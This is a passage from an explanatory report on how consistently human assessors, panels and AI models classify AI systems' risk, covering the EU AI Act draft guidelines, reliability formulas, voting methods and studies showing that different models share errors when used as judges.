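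Worked examples are most useful when they cover both sides of a boundary, because an assessor can then see which feature changes the category. The Commission's two recruitment examples, the database that files CVs and the tool that returns a shortlist, differ mainly in whether the software selects candidates, so an assessor who has read both knows to check for that.

New products can still fall between two examples. Suppose a recruiter asks a chatbot which candidates have welded underwater, and it replies with four names and a sentence about each. One assessor may see a searchable database and another a shortlisting tool. With a list of examples, they would disagree about which example is closest rather than about what "preparatory task" means. That is probably an easier question, but it still requires judgement.

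The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They may still lead assessors to agree. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems* notes that national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's approach, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) advises providers that contradict the guidelines to keep a written record of their reasons. Even a lawyer who finds an example in the guidelines unconvincing therefore has good reason to follow it.

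The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, a month later than planned. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the date for the final text. By early December, no one seems to have reported that the final text had been adopted.

### What tighter rules cost

A rule can make assessors agree on the wrong rating. Khastgir and colleagues' controllability table rates a slow pod with strong brakes, more than 6 metres from an obstacle, as C0 (the easiest to control) if a collision is one to two seconds away, but as C1 (harder to control) if it is more than two seconds away. Extra time should not make a collision harder to avoid, but the researchers had told the experts not to question the rules, so anyone who applied this one correctly would have given the same odd rating.

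People can also agree on a wrong answer when they apply a sensible definition to a system it doesn't quite fit. In the CSET experiment, 76% of people using framework D rated a drug interaction predictor's autonomy as medium, while the experts had rated it low. This was the only system whose autonomy people rated consistently under that framework.

The problem gets worse when products change faster than rules. A rule might classify a recruitment tool as high-risk only if it scores or ranks applicants. Assessors would apply this rule very consistently, but they would all exempt a language model that writes a warm paragraph about one applicant and a doubtful paragraph about another, even though recruiters would find the difference hard to ignore. A looser rule covering any tool that "influences the decision" would catch this product more often, but assessors would disagree more about other products.

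Suppose a strict rule puts 85 of 100 systems in the right category and every assessor applies it identically. Under a looser standard, each assessor gets 88 right but makes unrelated mistakes. Two assessors agree on all 100 systems under the strict rule and on about 79 under the looser one, so a regulator that measured only agreement would choose the less accurate option. That choice could still be reasonable, because providers can predict the result and the 15 mistakes are the same every time, so the regulator can find them and add examples to correct them.

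That case is weaker if providers learn where the mistakes are. Khastgir and colleagues note that car makers are always under pressure to reach lower safety levels, because higher ones make development more expensive. Under the rules in their experiment, a maker could put the speed of the pod's collision with a walking pedestrian at 15 km/h instead of 20. With exposure and controllability unchanged, the safety level would drop from C to B, although the pod would be no safer.

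The AI Act is open to the same tactic because providers write the statement of intended purpose. Once a published example lists "shortlisting" as high-risk and "searching" as exempt, a provider has an incentive to call its product a search tool. Assessors who read only that description would agree with each other more than before. To notice the mislabelling, one of them would have to enter a few criteria into the software and see whether it returns a shortlist.

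## Do panels and AI assessors give more consistent categories?

A panel's combined rating is usually more consistent than one person's, and even a few people can improve consistency a lot if their errors are unrelated. AI models can also agree well with people and with each other, especially on narrow questions. But models tend to make the same mistakes, so a unanimous rating from ten models is much weaker evidence than ten independent ratings.

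### How many assessors are enough?

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliable the average of several ratings will be. If r is the reliability of one assessor's ratings, such as an ICC, and k is the number of assessors:

Reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If one assessor's reliability is 0.40, six assessors give 6 × 0.40 / (1 + 5 × 0.40) = 2.4 / 3, or 0.80.

The formula works because unrelated errors partly cancel when averaged. If the real differences between AI systems have a variance of 2 and one assessor's errors have a variance of 3, real differences make up 2/5 of the variation, which is the 0.40. Averaging six assessors cuts the error variance to 3/6 = 0.5, so real differences make up 2/2.5 of the variation, or 0.80.

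| One assessor | Average of two | Average of three | Average of six | Assessors needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 16 |
| 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 6 |
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 3 |

The three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers had an ICC of 0.161 for the likelihood of harm. The formula predicts 0.37 for the average of all three, and Jafari and colleagues report 0.366. These figures had to match because both ICCs come from the same variances, so they illustrate the formula but don't test it. A test would compare the averages of two separate panels. If the formula holds, reaching 0.80 would take 21 such psychiatrists for likelihood and 42 for how clearly an answer states the chatbot's limits, the factor on which they agreed least.

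### When errors don't cancel

A panel of 42 psychiatrists probably wouldn't solve the problem with that factor. Psychiatrist A's grades for it averaged 3.8 and C's averaged 2.1, because only C insisted on an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. The midpoint, about 3, matches neither standard. A larger panel would give a steadier average, but the result would still depend on how many people like A and how many like C the organiser happened to recruit. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend keeping experts' separate ratings instead of averaging them. An organisation that has to publish one number may still need a compromise, but it should say that the number is a compromise.

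Averaging also can't remove a mistake that everyone shares. Suppose that, in the example above, a third of the error variance comes from a common misreading of "safety component". Averaging six assessors reduces the variance from their individual errors from 2 to 0.33 but leaves the variance from the shared error at 1. Real differences then make up 2/3.33, or 60%, of the variance in the average, and adding more assessors couldn't raise that share above 67%.

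The panel would look much better than that, with an ICC of 0.90 for these six assessors. A shared mistake makes assessors' ratings rise and fall together, just as a real difference between systems does, so the ICC counts the mistake as a real difference. In the Swiss triage study, 68 of the 69 nurses undertriaged the same level 1 patient, so almost any panel of them would have done the same.

### A vote, a third person or a discussion

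A panel can't average legal categories such as "exempt" and "high-risk", so it needs another way to combine its members' answers. Averages can also mislead on ordered scales. The three legal assessors gave a credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5 for compliance. Their average is 3.7, which is close to 4, a level none of them chose.

The simplest alternative is a majority vote. The borderline tool that 30% of competent assessors would call exempt would be called exempt by a majority of three 22% of the time, and by a majority of five 16% of the time. Votes are also easier to reproduce. Two individual assessors would agree 58% of the time, two panels of three 66% of the time, and two panels of five 73% of the time.

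A vote makes the result more predictable even if the law gives no clear answer, which is useful to providers. But the label "high-risk" doesn't show whether the panel split 3–2 or 5–0. And if most assessors are wrong about a case, voting makes a wrong category more likely. If five assessors judge independently and each has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time.

Another common method is to have two people rate each case independently and ask a third to settle any split. If the third person also judges independently, this gives the same answers as a majority of three, with fewer ratings. For the borderline tool, the first two would split 42% of the time, so it would need about 2.4 ratings on average instead of three.

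In practice, the third person is often senior and sees both earlier answers. One person's habits then determine the category whenever the first two assessors disagree. Nobody reviews a mistake that the first two share, because matching answers end the process. If each assessor misclassifies 10% of systems and their mistakes are unrelated, both will misclassify the same system about 1% of the time. If they make the same mistakes, that figure rises to 10%.

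Of these methods, only discussion lets a minority change the result by giving a good reason. Suppose two assessors call a recruitment tool exempt, but a third has noticed in the documentation that it profiles applicants, which rules out the exemption. A vote would wrongly exempt the tool, but in a discussion the third assessor would probably persuade the others. However, people also give way to whoever is most confident or senior, and the final record doesn't show whether they did that or were persuaded by a good reason.

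When a panel discusses cases until it reaches consensus, final agreement is always 100%, so it doesn't show how hard the cases were. Panels should therefore keep each assessor's ratings and reasons from before the discussion, because nobody can reconstruct them later. These records show which cases were close, which assessor is unusually strict, and which rule caused disagreement.

### Can a model agree with people better than they agree with each other?

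AI models are a cheap way to enlarge or replace a panel. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to search a database of AI incidents. The model decided whether each incident involved the right subject, such as self-driving vehicles, and the right kind of harm, such as injury or property damage. Without seeing the model's answers, three people checked a sample on self-driving vehicles and four checked one on chatbots and self-harm.

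| Average kappa | People with each other | Model with people |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles: subject | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Self-driving vehicles: harm | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Self-driving vehicles: both match | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Chatbots: subject | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Chatbots: harm | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Chatbots: both match | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The model agreed with people more than people agreed with each other on the combined question. It did worse on the separate questions in three of the four comparisons, most clearly in recognising harm from self-driving vehicles.

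The averages come from very few pairs. The vehicle averages use three pairs of people and three pairs of the model and a person, and the chatbot averages use six and four. One person matched the model perfectly on chatbots, and Mengesha and colleagues suspect that the model's labels had leaked. Without that pair, the average between the model and people falls from 0.81 to about 0.75, which is still above the average of 0.68 between people. Mengesha and colleagues ran one model once and describe the exercise as a sanity check.

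A model may agree with people more often than they agree with each other because it is more accurate. If each person is right 85% of the time and the model 95%, and their mistakes are unrelated, two people will agree 75% of the time and the model will agree with a person 82% of the time. The model may also agree more often because it gives the most popular answer, even when that answer is wrong. The study's only reference answers were the people's own labels, so its figures fit both explanations.

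### Three people and three models with the same rules

Berlin and Swanda at Cisco tested whether models apply a long definition of harmful content more consistently than people do. Their definition of harassment is over 300 lines long and includes decision steps, exclusions and worked examples. Three people and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1) used the same documents to judge the user's intent in 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public test of AI safety. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

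| Category | People split | Models split |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 17 | about 15 |
| Non-violent crime | 118 | 33 |
| Hate speech | 9 | about 5 |

The models were more consistent in every category, but the difference is large only for non-violent crime. Much of that difference may come from requests for copyrighted material, of which HarmBench has about 100. Three of Cisco's four human assessors didn't flag a typical one, although the definition explicitly covers piracy, so a majority vote would have overruled the one who did. Berlin and Swanda think the three felt that piracy isn't really a crime.

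That person's answer was right only in that it matched the document, which Berlin and Swanda's own team wrote with help from AI. They examined the 91 conversations where most people disagreed with most models, and found that the people had made two kinds of error. But they also report that the people's answers exposed a fault in an earlier version of the harassment rules. That version missed 26 cases, including requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians, and all four human assessors had called 23 of the 26 harassment. Models that applied that version faithfully could all have agreed on the wrong answer.

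In the study, detailed definitions reduced disagreement between models on real ChatGPT conversations by a factor of up to 57. For harassment, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about the user's intent in 24 of every 1,000 conversations with only a one-paragraph definition, and in one of every 1,000 with the full document.

Harassment is very rare in ordinary conversations, however, so the disagreement rate of one in 1,000 mostly reflects agreement about harmless ones. The researchers sampled 200 suspicious conversations, representing 0.88% of all traffic. If all the remaining disagreements were among those, as the narrow margin of error suggests, the two models still disagreed on roughly 23 of the 200, or 11%. The long definition seems to have been best at preventing false alarms. In many of the remaining disagreements, the models cited different rules from the same document.

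### Medical risks

In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) had three small models rate 1,200 chatbot answers to real patients' questions. The models scored each answer for six kinds of risky language on a severity scale from 0 to 5, with written descriptions of levels 1, 3 and 5.

| Type of risk | Alpha for severity |
|---|---|
| Doses | 0.71 |
| How urgently to seek care | 0.66 |
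| Drugs not to combine | 0.62 |
| Instructions to start, stop or change treatment | 0.53 |
| Overconfident claims | 0.31 |
| High-alert medicines | 0.19 |

Doshi's explanation is that models agree when they can look for particular words, such as "mg", and disagree when the task requires clinical judgement. This fits the top of the table better than the bottom, where high-alert medicines come from a published list and the rule for overconfidence names the hedging words to look for. But a judge also has to decide whether an answer merely mentions insulin or tells the patient how to use it, which a list doesn't settle. The alpha for high-alert medicines would also have been lower if few answers contained one.

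Doshi averages the three models' ratings. If the models' errors are unrelated, the Spearman–Brown formula implies that averaging would raise a reliability of 0.71 to about 0.88, but one of 0.19 only to about 0.42. Because Doshi wrote the rating instructions and had no clinician's ratings for comparison, even the 0.71 shows only that the models applied the instructions similarly.

### An answer key for the AI Act

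The test closest to the legal question is the *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, which has 339 short descriptions of AI systems at four risk levels. A Mistral model received each description with relevant articles of the Act and chose a risk level. The researchers report F1 scores, which combine the share of systems in a category that the model correctly identified with the share of its answers for that category that were correct.

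| Level | Systems | Found | Answers that were right | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 89% | 86% | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 88% | 82% | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 88% | 51% | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 29% | 97% | 0.45 |

The model matched the key on about 71% of the systems (a kappa of roughly 0.62). It rarely assigned "minimal", and about half of its "limited" labels were wrong.

The answer key is itself doubtful, because the researchers asked another model, gpt-oss-120b, to invent systems for a given risk level and then treated that level as the correct answer. For prohibited systems, they told the model to include clear violations, so some descriptions give the answer away. One product is described as nudging shoppers "without their conscious awareness", which a provider is unlikely to write about its own software. Scores on real product descriptions would probably be lower.

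The researchers also defined "limited" partly by Article 10, on data governance, although that article sets duties for high-risk systems, so a model that knew the law well could lose marks. They acknowledge that some cases are ambiguous, such as one written as high-risk in which a system manipulates social media to influence voters. They also acknowledge that legal experts still need to check the set.

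In an older test, *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) had four low-cost models answer SSVC's questions about 384 software flaws. They compared the resulting priorities with ones based on labels from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA doesn't label the effect on an organisation's mission, so the researchers supplied that answer themselves. Agreement was only slightly better than chance (kappa 0.06 to 0.10), and the models tended to rate flaws as too urgent. The models included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

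### Nine models, two votes

A model can be perfectly consistent and still useless, as a program that labels every system high-risk would be. The model judge that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues tried on their generated requirements did no better than a constant answer. Taking the majority answer from ten runs of one model removes some random variation, but a model that misreads "preparatory task" will misread it the same way in most runs.

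Using different models helps less than one might hope. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models answered about 1,000 questions with known answers, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is:

Effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

For nine models with a correlation of 0.39, the effective number of independent votes is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At the same correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

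All nine models were right on 290 questions, and all nine were wrong on another 51. If their errors had been unrelated, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one question. If they chose the same wrong answer on each of the 51, about 15% of their unanimous verdicts were wrong. The answer key may be wrong on some of the 51, which would also make every model look wrong.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten models worth about 3.5 independent votes. Models still shared errors when they came from different families or were given different styles of prompt. Mixing models is still better than copying one, because two models that differed only in the random seed used in training had more similar errors than different models did on average.

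If many providers classify their products with the same few models, their categories would match closely, and a regulator could mistake that agreement for evidence that the rule is clear. A provider could also try several models and prompts in an afternoon and keep the most convenient answer, which is much cheaper than collecting opinions from lawyers.

### Would a shared mistake show?

Models increasingly check other models' work too. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues had GPT-5-mini extract companies' responses from news reports about AI incidents. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared 375 of the extracted statements with the articles and judged 325 (87%) faithful. Using models from different companies helps, but a statement that both models misread would still count as faithful.

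One way to compare the studies is to ask what would happen if every model in them made the same mistake.

| Study | Reference answer | Who wrote it | Would a shared mistake show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha and colleagues | The people's labels | The human assessors | Only if the people didn't make it too |
| Berlin and Swanda, three models | The written definition | The researchers, with AI | No, the models would look more consistent |
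| Doshi | None, only rating instructions | Doshi | No, alpha would rise |
| *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* | The level requested in the prompt | The researchers, with descriptions by a model | Only if the model that wrote the descriptions didn't make it too |
| Al Haddad and colleagues | Official labels, plus one assumed answer | CISA and the researchers | Yes, unless the key contains it too |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | A second model's verdict | Claude Opus 5.5 | Only if the second model didn't make it too |

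None of these studies compares a model's AI Act categories with ones that lawyers chose independently. The appliedAI Institute came closest, but its reviewers saw the models' vote before they decided. If they had first classified even 50 of the German startups without seeing the vote, the results would have shown whether they were correcting the models or following them.
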